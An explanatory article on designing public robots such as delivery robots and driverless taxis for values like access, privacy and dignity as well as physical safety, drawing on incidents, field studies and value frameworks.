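# Designing Robots in Public Places for Human Values as Well as Safety

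## What does it mean to design a robot for values as well as safety?

A public robot is one that moves or acts with substantial autonomy in places open to everyone, such as streets, pavements, stations and shops. Delivery robots, driverless taxis and security robots are familiar examples, and humanoids are starting to appear. Most of the people these robots affect are bystanders, who didn't request the robot's services and weren't asked whether they wanted it there. Engineers have well-tested methods for preventing robots from injuring bystanders. Designing for values means also making the robot behave acceptably in ways that aren't measured by counting injuries, such as whether it films passers-by or gets in their way.

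Suppose a delivery robot is partway down a kerb ramp (the short slope between pavement and road) when its sensors detect someone coming the other way, a wheelchair user halfway across the street. The software cannot predict what the person will do, so the robot stops. This is its safest option, since a small stationary machine rarely hurts anyone. But the robot is now blocking the person's only way onto the pavement, and the lights are about to change.

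By stopping, the robot has made itself less likely to bump into someone, but it has made a car more likely to hit the wheelchair user. It is also denying that person the use of a ramp the city built for wheelchair users, which would be a problem even on an empty street.

A safety engineer could rightly reply that the first problem comes from analyzing safety too narrowly. If the analysis covers the whole crossing instead of just the robot, stopping no longer looks safe. That is a good reason to widen the analysis, but doing so doesn't address the second problem, because on the empty street there is no injury to prevent.

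Other cautious manoeuvres have the same problem. The AIhub article *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) warns that a vehicle that stops whenever it is uncertain could itself become a traffic hazard. Pulling over is not always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software began to pull over when it should have stayed still.

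### Which robots, and how many

Many robots already meet the definition's two conditions, "public" and "substantial autonomy". The first excludes welding arms behind factory fences and vacuum cleaners in people's flats, and the second excludes machines that a person steers the whole way by remote control.

Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves into the Mainstream*, a company release from spring 2026, reports a fleet of more than 3,000 pavement robots in over 300 locations across eight countries, and more than 10 million completed deliveries. It also cites a 97% approval rate among students on US campuses. That figure will soon matter less, because Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would wind down its US campus operations and concentrate on groceries and hot food in European and American cities. Many people on a city pavement will never order anything from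 the robots they meet there. The company estimates that its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. A competitor, Serve Robotics (2026), reported in August that its robots had added laundry to their food, grocery and healthcare deliveries.

Driverless taxis operate on a larger scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to data from the state's utilities regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In November, the company put its total at more than half a million trips a week. All were on surface streets because California had just barred its cars from freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways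 after work zone incursions*). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October and had logged more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, according to Baidu's quarterly results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

Public humanoids are harder to count because the totals built or sold include robots that sort parts in closed warehouses, where bystanders don't meet them, as well as those that greet customers in shops.

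### Hazard, risk and what safety engineering does

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy body moving at speed, a battery that could catch fire, or an arm strong enough to break a bone. Risk is a measure of that harm, usually its probability multiplied by its severity, so a rare but severe harm can be a greater risk than a common but minor one.

Some invented numbers for the kerb ramp illustrate this. Suppose reversing off the ramp carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of bumping someone, and a bruise has a severity of 1. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.0001. Standing still removes that risk but keeps the wheelchair user in the road for perhaps another twenty seconds. If the chance of a car hitting them in that time is one in a million, and the severity is 1,000, the risk is 0.001, ten times the risk the robot avoided by stopping. An engineer who counts only the harms the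 robot itself could inflict will still conclude that stopping is safer.

Safety engineers go through everything the machine will do, and everywhere it will do it, and ask what could go wrong at each step. They include failures (a camera gets dirty) and foreseeable misbehaviour by other people (a child climbs on). They estimate the risk of each hazard and then work on the worst ones. The best remedy is a change to the design, such as a lighter body or a lower top speed. Protective devices, such as a soft bumper or an emergency stop, come next, and warnings come last because people overlook them. The engineers then estimate the risks again, and they stop once the remaining risk is acceptable.

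Physical safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk of bodily injury. No machine that moves among people is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable and for whom. The definition of safety therefore already includes a value judgement, even before anyone considers privacy or access.

These methods can work very well. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with benchmarks for human drivers in five metropolitan areas. By its own calculations, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes overall and 93% fewer that involved pedestrians. But a car could block a kerb ramp on every one of those miles without changing either percentage. Even if another vehicle hit the person waiting in the road, the crash might well be attributed to that vehicle's driver.

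### From a value to something testable

A value is something people consider important in how they are treated or how they live, such as privacy, dignity, fairness or access. Physical safety is one of many such values. In their survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, Yang and colleagues divide the governance of these systems into nine dimensions. Privacy and fairness are each a dimension, with accessibility under fairness, while physical safety is one entry under one of the nine.

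A value is too vague to build from. Nobody can program "access" or test for it on a Tuesday afternoon. Two further steps lead towards something an engineer can use. A norm is a general expectation about conduct that serves a value, and a requirement is a statement about a system precise enough to be tested. For the kerb ramp, the chain might run like this:

- **Value:** access. People who use wheels should be able to get around the city as freely as people who walk.
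- **Norm:** a robot gives way to anyone who needs a kerb ramp.
- **Requirement:** when a person approaching a ramp comes within five metres of it, a robot on the ramp clears it within four seconds.

A tester can check the last of these with a tape measure and a stopwatch. At about a metre per second, a plausible pace for a wheelchair, a person takes five seconds to cover five metres, so a robot that clears the ramp in four gives them no reason to slow down. A ten-second limit would be just as easy to test, but it would leave the person waiting in the road for five seconds. The choice of time limit therefore affects how well the requirement protects the value.

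Each step leaves something out. Access also covers doorways and narrow pavements, which this norm leaves out. A robot could meet the requirement by clearing the ramp in three seconds, but do so by backing onto the textured paving that blind pedestrians use to find the crossing. It could also fail the test harmlessly, by staying put while the wheelchair user chats to a friend four metres away. Designers therefore need to record which value each requirement serves, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a robot that passes the test also serves that value on the street.

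### How a planner chooses

The planner, the software that chooses a robot's next actions or path, has to meet such requirements. *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* (Walker, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes planning systems as reasoning about the actions open to a robot and producing a course of action from a model of its surroundings. A moving robot does this repeatedly, often several times a second.

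In one turn of the loop on the ramp, the planner might use the latest estimate of where everything is to generate four candidate plans: stay put, reverse up to the pavement, edge to one side, or drive on into the road. It predicts what would happen over the next few seconds under each plan, then rejects any that break a constraint, a condition a plan must meet whatever its other merits. If the constraint is "never come within a metre of a person", the planner rejects driving on, because the robot would pass too close to the wheelchair, and edging aside, because the ramp is too narrow.

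That leaves staying put and reversing. The planner scores each plan with a formula called a cost function and chooses the plan with the lowest score. Suppose this function adds points for lateness, for jerky movement and for travelling in a direction where the sensors see poorly. Reversing adds points for all three, while staying put adds only a few for lateness. So the robot carries out the first fraction of a second of the plan to stay put, then repeats the loop, with the same result for as long as the person is there.

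The robot has not malfunctioned when it puts a tidy manoeuvre ahead of a wheelchair user's way out of the road. Its designers never decided that the manoeuvre matters more, but their formula leaves out the time the robot makes other people wait, which has the same effect as giving that time a weight of zero.

Every planner contains value judgements, even if its designers never thought about ethics. A clearance of one metre instead of half a metre makes passers-by more comfortable, but it also slows deliveries and leaves the robot stuck in people's way more often. Whoever sets the clearance decides how much delay it is worth. According to AIhub, designers typically optimise today's autonomous systems for safety and efficiency, and not necessarily for social acceptance or ethical values. Walker and colleagues list safety and respect for the values of people nearby as two separate demands on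 a planner, and they want ethical principles to be easy to encode and adjust. They also ask planners to account for the scarce resources a robot uses, including lifts and "the available supply of human patience".

Priorities of this kind seldom come to public notice, but one set did in July 2026, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo with the US road-safety regulator that covered 3,871 of its driving systems. Some cars had entered freeway construction zones at speed. The report gives two possible reasons: the car did not recognise the zone, or the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Part of the remedy was to rank construction zones higher. Both sides of that ranking concern physical safety, so even a planner that cared for nothing else would have to put one danger ahead of another. (The new ranking and the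 other changes did not settle the matter, since it was further work-zone incursions that led to California's freeway ban in November.)

A planner like this works out each choice as it arises. Engineers can instead give the robot a policy, a complete rule for which action to take in each situation, so that the robot only has to recognise its situation and apply the rule. They can write a small policy by hand or train a model to serve as a large one. A planner also has a policy in effect, because its constraint and cost function together determine what the robot will do in every situation it could meet, even though nobody has written that policy out or read it.

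### What changes when nobody is watching

A human courier on the ramp would see the wheelchair, step back and probably forget about it. The employer doesn't have to foresee the encounter, because the courier uses ordinary judgement, which Starship's robots lack. In *Starship Robots Perform 10 Million Autonomous Deliveries*, van der Hoeven says the robots operate at Level 4, meaning that within set conditions they need no person ready to take over, and that they make more than 125,000 road crossings a day. If one crossing in a thousand led to a choice like the one on the ramp, the fleet would face 125 such choices a day.

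Someone still has to make those choices, either beforehand or remotely. The designers can make them in advance, as with the four-second requirement, but only for the situations they thought of. The robot can learn from examples of how people behave, though it then learns bad habits as well as good ones. Or it can wait and leave the choice to a person, usually a remote operator, who can advise it or drive it. That requires a working connection, and Walker and colleagues caution that a practical planner cannot count on one. It also takes time, and the wheelchair user has only a few seconds before the lights change.

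A bad setting can make robots block ramps wherever the fleet goes, whereas one inconsiderate courier blocks only one ramp. A correction can spread just as widely. Waymo began updating its recalled cars on 16 June and had updated every one capable of driverless operation by 29 June. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a blocked ramp leaves no dent or injury report to alert them.

AIhub's article proposes that designers fix some priorities beforehand (safety might always come before comfort), let others vary with the context, and have the vehicle pass certain decisions to a higher authority, such as the passenger or a fleet management system. Often there will be no passenger, since pavement robots never carry one and, on Hubbard's account of the California data, Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there empty. The fleet's operator, who has a delivery to complete, must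 then decide on behalf of the person in the road.

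## What has gone wrong with robots already on streets and pavements?

In October 2019 a Starship delivery robot idling on a kerb ramp blocked Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, as she crossed a busy avenue. The Canadian magazine Policy Options later quoted her description of "sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green". The university paused its trial of some 25 robots about two hours after she described the incident on Twitter (Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*).

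This incident, like the imagined one on the ramp, was a failure of both safety and access. Two other wheelchair users told Martines about problems that mainly concerned access. Alisa Grishman had been stuck behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three cycles of the traffic lights. Heather Tomko said that when she meets a robot she can't get round, she has to turn back and find another place to cross.

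Starship replied that it took such matters very seriously. It changed its map of that intersection so that its robots would leave more room, and began reviewing other intersections around the campus. The change may well keep robots off one ramp, but it does not give them a rule about giving way. The company did not answer questions about how many access complaints it had received. Before the trial, the city had made Starship meet a local accessibility programme because officials were worried about exactly these pedestrians.

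### Crashes and falls

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago. Two days later a robot from a rival company, Coco Robotics, smashed a shelter in another neighbourhood, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Serve told 404 Media that it knew of no injuries (*Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*). Both crashes were still failures of physical safety, because people sit behind that glass.

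The companies later gave different explanations, reported in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once, when normally one catches what another misses. That reasoning assumes the sensors fail independently. If each misses an obstacle once in a hundred times, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it once in a million. But clean glass in dull light could defeat several sensors for the same reason, making a joint failure more likely than that. Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters.

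Coco blamed poor light and a remote operator, who had chosen to steer around a post by going through the shelter. Coco retrained its operators never to go through shelters, even when the way looks clear. It also said this was its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries.

People have also been hurt by tripping over robots. A man running for a bus in Chicago in autumn 2025 tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches and a tetanus shot, Government Technology reports. Serve says he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a Chicago man, possibly the same one, who stumbled over a robot and cut his eyelid on the flag meant to make it easier to see.

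### Robots in the way

On Monday 31 August 2026 a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco robots clogging a Chicago pavement, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised. In its full statement, included in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company said that an error made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, that staff cleared them within minutes, and that it had since fixed the routing. Nobody seems to have been in danger, and each robot may have been driving well, because the mistake lay in how the company sent them out together.

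Most complaints concern smaller nuisances. A restaurant worker interviewed for ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes* described several robots taking up much of the pavement while they waited outside for orders. About 2,500 people had by then signed a petition to pause the robots until the city provided more safety data. Serve's representative said he welcomed any feedback. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia who made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots instead of stepping aside. Police arrested her for it in October 2026.

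Driverless taxis can obstruct far more people at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped at intersections and held up the traffic behind them. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation as a precaution, and that so many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed.

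Driverless cars have failed on both safety and law by passing stopped school buses. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after footage showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. Austin's school district reported at least 19 similar passes in the first months of its school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo pointed to its low rate of injuries to pedestrians, accepted that its cars should do better, and issued a recall in December. No child had been hit, but American law generally requires drivers to stop for such a bus even when they can see that nobody is about to cross. A car that judged the risk for itself each time might therefore break the law repeatedly, even if it never hit a child.

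### What the cameras keep

A robot needs cameras to find its way, and passers-by can't tell what happens to the pictures. Some are evidently stored. Serve and Coco told CBS News that they review "all evidence", including video, when someone reports a safety problem, and Kashani could describe how the shelter's glass had looked from the robot's viewpoint.

Companies can also share footage with others. In 2023 Serve gave Los Angeles police video from one of its robots after two men tried to steal it, and the case ended in convictions. Few people would object to this, but the same cameras record everyone else on the pavement, who have no contract with Serve and no practical way to refuse. This kind of privacy failure causes no visible damage, so bystanders seldom have anything to report.

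### Forty near-misses in five days

Incident reports come from people who were hurt or annoyed enough to make one, so they miss ordinary encounters. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) used cameras fixed to poles to film ten busy spots on the campus of Northern Arizona University, where Starship robots had been delivering food since 2019. They recorded for five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes and the breaks between classes.

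They measured post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one party leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other party arriving there. They called an encounter dangerous if that gap was 1.5 seconds or less, moderate if it was up to three seconds, and normal if it was up to five. They excluded encounters that a person had started on purpose, which left 201. Of the 192 that involved pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous and 66 were moderate.

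Policy Options puts the moderate ones at 60 and says the robots were mostly to blame. The study doesn't support that claim about blame. It found that the robot reached the crossing point first in 57% of encounters, and it describes the robot as having initiated the conflict in those cases, but arriving first doesn't by itself mean the robot was at fault. In 12 encounters the gap was zero, and Northern Arizona University's public summary, *Got robot delivery?*, calls these collisions. Gehrke and colleagues say a zero could mean either a crash or a person's body passing directly above the robot, presumably in mid-stride.

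"Dangerous" is also a strong word for what the study measured. Its definition covers someone walking at 1.4 metres per second who is still two metres from the point where their path crosses the robot's when the robot clears it. People on a crowded path pass that close to one another all the time, though the researchers did not count how often. They concede that their thresholds are "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". About 16 robots an hour went past a typical camera, so the 40 dangerous encounters amount to very roughly one for every 75 passes.

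The comparisons within the study are more useful than the totals. When the robot reached the crossing point first, the odds of a more serious encounter were nearly six times as high, other things being equal. When robot and person met head-on, the odds were about half as high, probably because people could see the robot coming. Serious encounters clustered where paths were narrow or crossed each other. A company could reroute its robots to avoid these places without changing their software.

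These findings come from one campus, one make of robot and a week of clear weather, with few of the older or disabled pedestrians a city robot would meet. In a companion survey of 522 people at the university, mostly students, those who often ordered from the robots tended to be more comfortable with the idea of having to dodge one. On a city street, far more of the people who have to dodge robots will never have ordered from one.

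### Who gets out of the way

Gehrke and colleagues recorded 169 encounters between robots and pedestrians, and the pedestrian swerved in 105 of them. The robots often took evasive action too. Still, a robot's safety record looks better when pedestrians prevent collisions by stepping aside.

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, studied this kind of adjustment moment by moment. They collected six hours of video of two models of floor-cleaning robot in a large European airport, picked out forty episodes and transcribed 22 short clips. In one clip, a robot stops directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. They stop too, unsure whether it is letting them pass. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, but the robot then sets off into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child clear. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have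 been gone before any of them reached it.

The researchers call this the halting problem. An earlier study found it in driverless cars, which may appear to give way and then start moving just as the other driver does. Stopping works as a safety measure only if people nearby can tell what the stop means.

Other clips show robots that detect people but fail to recognise what they are doing. One robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The customers part to let it through, but it stops, wiggles and goes round the end. Another moves towards a couple's luggage outside a toilet, forcing them to snatch up their bags, then stops in front of the door. At a boarding gate, a cleaning supervisor had to drive a robot out of a crowd of arriving passengers.

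The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. Brown and colleagues were not evaluating the robots and chose clips that show trouble clearly, so the clips can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They argue that the robots seemed good enough because passengers and cleaners kept compensating for their shortcomings. Most passengers can do this easily, but Tomko can't step off a kerb to let a robot by, and someone who doesn't see a robot coming can't swerve.

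Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, turned several years of field studies of Starship robots and driverless shuttle buses into a framework for designers, published in 2025. It asks them to consider four characteristics of a place:

- **Localism:** whether the robot suits the place's identity and customs. Some Finnish supermarkets, for example, have painted parking areas for delivery robots.
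- **Environments:** the surfaces, weather, plants and loose objects a robot will meet. Safety drivers on the shuttle buses ended up carrying grass clippers, because tall grass kept triggering emergency stops.
- **Activities:** what people do there and when. The same shuttles blocked a road near a school while parents were dropping off children, until the operators moved the start of service to after the rush.
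- **Sociability:** how people respond to the robot, whether by helping it, testing it or kicking it.

Much of the help people give robots goes unnoticed. They lift robots out of snow, clear obstacles for them and step off the pavement to let them through. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found residents of the city freeing stuck robots within months of the robots' arrival, apparently in good humour. This help is still unpaid work, and a company that counts only completed deliveries will miss it. The framework draws on selected examples, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of this work there is. Pelikan and colleagues note that the work can also be an argument for keeping robots away from some places or events.

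### Do bad manners make a robot less safe?

It would be convenient if engineers could make a robot safe first and polite afterwards. A team at the University of Hertfordshire tested one reason to doubt this, namely that people may not act on a safety warning from a robot that has been rude to them. Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian describe the experiment in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*

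Thirty people took part, one at a time, in a house the university uses for robot research. Each solved sudoku puzzles while a robot patrolled the rooms and interrupted with four warnings: the oven was on, some power plugs were on (twice), and a second robot in the bedroom was overheating. For half the participants, the robot followed ordinary social norms. It kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" It greeted the other half with "Another one, then," passed too close, interrupted from behind and said "Hey!" The wording of the warnings was the same for everyone.

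People tended to respond more often to the polite robot than to the rude one. The difference was clearest at the second warning about the plugs, when fewer people were responding to either robot. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but left the appliance on, and those who switched off the plugs took longer on average than people with the polite robot. The two groups gave similar ratings of how dangerous the hazards were, so if the difference is real, it probably isn't because the rude robot made an oven seem less dangerous.

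The difference may not be real, since none of the results was statistically significant and Holthaus and colleagues call the study preliminary. With 15 people in each group, even if everyone had obeyed the polite robot, at least five would have had to ignore the rude one for the difference to be significant on a standard test (Fisher's exact test, at the usual 5% level). The experimenters also changed distance, position, head angle and wording all at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Holthaus and colleagues report that the polite robot made a better impression on every item, but their own averages put the rude one very slightly ahead on warmth, at 2.79 against 2.70.

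*Social norms and the credibility of interactive robots in safety-critical scenarios* (2025), a later notice for a University of Hertfordshire doctoral project, still describes this as a trial study and proposes further experiments. The participants were also guests in a house who had agreed to deal with a robot, so they represent bystanders poorly. The airport footage is better evidence that safety and social norms are hard to engineer separately, because the stop meant to prevent a collision made a mother and child hurry out of the way.

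### What incident reports leave out

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to Government Technology. But the city's permits require the companies to report injuries, CBS News says, which would not include a robot keeping a wheelchair user waiting. Chicago added a category for robots to its 311 complaints line only in December 2025, GRASP Lab notes. Complaints could therefore rise in 2026 even if the robots behave no worse.

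Rates of rare events are uncertain even when every event is counted. If we take Coco's figure as one collision with a structure in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. The figure also doesn't show how many pedestrians the robots passed in those miles, or how many of them had to move.

Causes are even harder for outsiders to establish. The companies hold the sensor logs and operators' records, so the public explanations of both shelter crashes come from them. Accounts differ even on whether the man who tripped while running for his bus was visibly hurt.

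Hardly anyone reports encounters that go well. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti observe in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* that the most common responses to a robot range from a brief adjustment to virtually ignoring it. Bayard Elfvin, whose firm's security camera recorded the Serve robot going through the bus shelter, told reporters that the robots "don't really bother me", though he thought they had some issues to work out.

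## Which values matter, and to whom?

After Emily Ackerman described being stuck in the road in Pittsburgh, some people accused her of "whining", since she "was not hit by a car". Han, Li and colleagues (2024) report this backlash in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* as a sign of how little people understand such encounters. Her critics considered only whether she was injured. Anyone who thinks her complaint was fair has to explain what people around a robot are entitled to besides physical safety, and researchers have drawn up lists of values that might help.

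### Two lists made for robots indoors

The HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass is a web tool that takes designers through eight values, with questions about each. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) explain how they made it in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. They began with a scoping review, which maps what a field has discussed, and searched four databases for articles from 2006 to 2023 on ethics or values and social robots in care, education or the home. They kept 43 papers from 734 distinct records, copied out 235 relevant passages, and sorted these into 24 topics under nine values.

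They then held two online focus groups with six experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology. The experts looked for values in four invented scenarios about care, autism therapy, teaching and housework, and then criticised the list. Several of their criticisms changed it. Equality became equity, because people with different needs may have to be treated differently to end up equally well off. Honour became dignity. The experts also separated autonomy, the freedom to make up one's own mind, from agency, the freedom to act. The final list has 26 topics under eight values, all of which apply in public places too:

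| Value | What it covers | An example in a public place |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Being physically free to act, without depending on others | A robot leaves a wheelchair user room to carry on |
| Connectedness | Whether robots support human contact or replace it | A station replaces its staff with a guide robot, and a regular traveller loses someone to talk to |
| Privacy | What the robot records, who sees it, and the feeling of being watched | A security robot films people sitting on a bench |
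| Autonomy | Freedom from manipulation and emotional dependence | A shop's humanoid nudges customers towards the dearer brand |
| Equity | Treatment according to need, absence of bias, and someone to hold accountable | A robot waits longer for a person on crutches |
| Dignity | Respect, and honesty about being a machine | A robot stuck in snow doesn't feign distress to get help |
| Virtue | The habits people pick up from dealing with robots | Children get used to kicking delivery robots |
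| Welfare | Physical safety, wellbeing and learning | A robot slows down in a crowd |

One expert thought the list should also include power, particularly who makes the decisions, and gave the example of a single corporation controlling all robots. Power is not among the final 26 topics. The closest topic, accountability (under equity), covers who is responsible for what a robot does, but not who decides what it does. For example, a company could accept full responsibility whenever its robots block a ramp and still be the only one deciding where they wait.

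Abbo and colleagues tested the tool with 20 of the 46 HRI researchers they had recruited. Each applied it to two of four scenarios, and the test took 70 minutes on average. The participants tended to agree that the tool had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 out of 5), but were lukewarm about using it in their own studies (2.90). They found it thought-provoking, but because no comparison group worked without it, the pilot doesn't show whether it leads to better robots.

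The Compass is a good checklist for a care robot, but it has gaps when applied to robots outdoors. The review left out service and transport robots, and more than half of its papers were about healthcare. Only one of the 26 topic descriptions mentions bystanders. The safety description says that the robot "does not harm the users". The topic called "access" refers to access to the robot's data.

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, made a list of ten norms for household robots, drawing on earlier studies of attitudes to robots and on work in ethics. A robot should keep people safe, consider their feelings, protect their privacy, secure sensitive information, work efficiently, obey social rules, follow its owner's commands, accommodate other people's behaviour, tell the truth, and be loyal, which they define as maximising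 the owner's interest. (Some of these, such as privacy, are closer to values than to norms.)

The list was the starting point for a survey on what a robot should do when its norms conflict. The researchers showed 15 scenarios to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China, who rated each possible action from 1 to 7. In one, a robot that has learned to keep right in a hallway meets someone walking towards it on the same side. Both groups wanted the robot to move over, even though the other person was breaking the rule. The average rating for "stay on the right" was 2.65 among Americans and 3.34 among Chinese respondents. Both groups rated staying on the right even lower when the person was elderly or disabled.

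### What changes when nobody chose the robot

The owner of a household robot chose to have it, can change its settings and can switch it off, so it is reasonable for command and loyalty to be on the list. On a pavement, the owner is usually a company with nobody present, and a robot that maximises the company's interest could occupy a place on a ramp that someone else needs. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) notes that when no operator is there, a robot's actions reflect the principles of its designer or the corporation behind it.

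A robot may film bystanders before they notice it, so they have no chance to consent, and they can't configure it. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) describes blind people touring a museum with a robotic guide and continually deciding when to follow it and when to act on their own. A blind person who meets somebody else's delivery robot has no such control over it.

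People who meet a robot in public may not know whose it is. Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 people who were blind or had low vision, including Kat, who regularly met delivery robots on pavements. "I don't know if there's anybody watching them," she said of the robots, whereas a child's tricycle has a child on it. The *FIT Guidelines*, part of a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, advise designers to show who owns a robot, make human involvement visible and signal that the robot is regulated. That would help most passers-by, but Kat would need the same information in a form she could hear or look up on her phone.

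### Access for disabled people

Access requires a robot to leave people a route they can use, and a gap alone may not be enough. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, and all worried about competing with robots for space. Someone who leaves the pavement to let a robot pass may not be able to get back on. One man said his wheelchair could "sink into the grass". Three people pointed out that a robot that stops to let them by might stop where they were heading, and steering a manual wheelchair round it takes time and effort.

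Some of the blind people in Bhat and Zhao's study worried less about being hurt than about a robot breaking their cane or confusing their guide dog. Losing a cane can leave someone stranded even if they are unhurt. One participant, Rose, had heard of guide dogs and robots getting stuck because neither moved aside.

All 17 wanted robots to make a distinctive sound, but that would not suit everyone. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights advocate, describes waiting for a delivery robot to back up, then walking round it when it didn't. A wheelchair user might have heard a warning and still had no way round. A robot that gets out of the way by itself would help both of them, because neither would have to notice a signal or manoeuvre around it.

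These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show how common it is. Most of Han and colleagues' participants were in their twenties and thirties, and they responded to pictures and videos on a call. Only six of Bhat and Zhao's participants had used or encountered a delivery robot. Participants also expressed some support for the robots. Bhat and Zhao's gave delivery robots an average of 5.4 out of 7 for safety, and 80% of Han and colleagues' were interested in using them. Starship says in *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) that it contacts disability organisations when it launches somewhere new, and that what it has learned from them has improved its robots.

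### Privacy and dignity

If a robot needs cameras to steer, respecting privacy means keeping only the data it needs and letting people find out what it keeps. John, who has low vision and may not notice a camera that a sighted person would see, told Bhat and Zhao how distressing it is that "somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". The study's strongest complaints were about drones, which can hover over private property, but a pavement robot's cameras create the same imbalance.

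The cameras can also help the people they film. Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports that Coco's robots can send BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, alerts about obstacles such as badly parked scooters. Coco says the data is completely anonymised. These alerts need only the obstacle's location and type, so they give the company no reason to keep pictures of passers-by.

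Dignity is harder to specify. One wheelchair user in Han and colleagues' study said that a robot has to recognise wheelchairs before it can treat their users respectfully, and wanted it to say "excuse me" when it passed close by. A robot can do this without pretending to be embarrassed, which matters because a polite, humanlike robot can also take advantage of people. Participants in van der Schoor and colleagues' workshops in Brussels said that humanlike design helped them to trust a robot, and some developed friendly feelings towards it. The researchers find this ethically questionable because the design affects people almost without their knowing.

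### Fairness

If a robot makes every pedestrian take one step to the left, it treats them all equally. Most will hardly notice, but someone in a manual wheelchair may have to stop, turn and push off again. The Compass's notion of equity would have the robot do more of the moving when it meets that person, because the same request costs them more. (How a robot should share out the risk of injury is a harder problem, which depends on how its planner counts risk.)

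Fairness also concerns who benefits. Girma points out that American cities have kerb cuts because disabled activists protested for them in the 1960s and 1970s and later used disability law to get them built. Kerb cuts also help parents with pushchairs and delivery companies, whose robots could not cross a road without them. Han and colleagues' participants felt that delivery alone offered disabled people too little in return, and were keener on robots that clear snow or report potholes.

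### Law, courtesy and shared space

People expect a public robot to obey the law, but a robot can do that and still be a nuisance. Han and colleagues report that Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh 500 pounds before loading and travel at up to 12 miles an hour, more than three times the 3.4 miles an hour that the researchers showed participants as a normal speed. The hallway survey suggests that people don't want robots to follow minor rules rigidly, at least when giving way would harm nobody.

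The law can even restrict courtesy. Nine of the 15 participants in Han and colleagues' study wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. But Fiedler, writing from Berlin, notes in *What's appropriate?!* that the rules for autonomous robots in traffic allow sound signals only as warnings, so a robot on the street needs a special permit to greet people aloud.

Courtesy between strangers depends on both knowing what to expect. Reena, one of Bhat and Zhao's blind participants, didn't know whether to treat a robot like a car or whether she should wait for it. She wanted either a standard etiquette that everybody knows or a robot that tells her what to do. A courteous robot also shouldn't ask for much attention. One of Han and colleagues' participants predicted that robots would quickly become unpopular if dealing with them forced people to stop for long.

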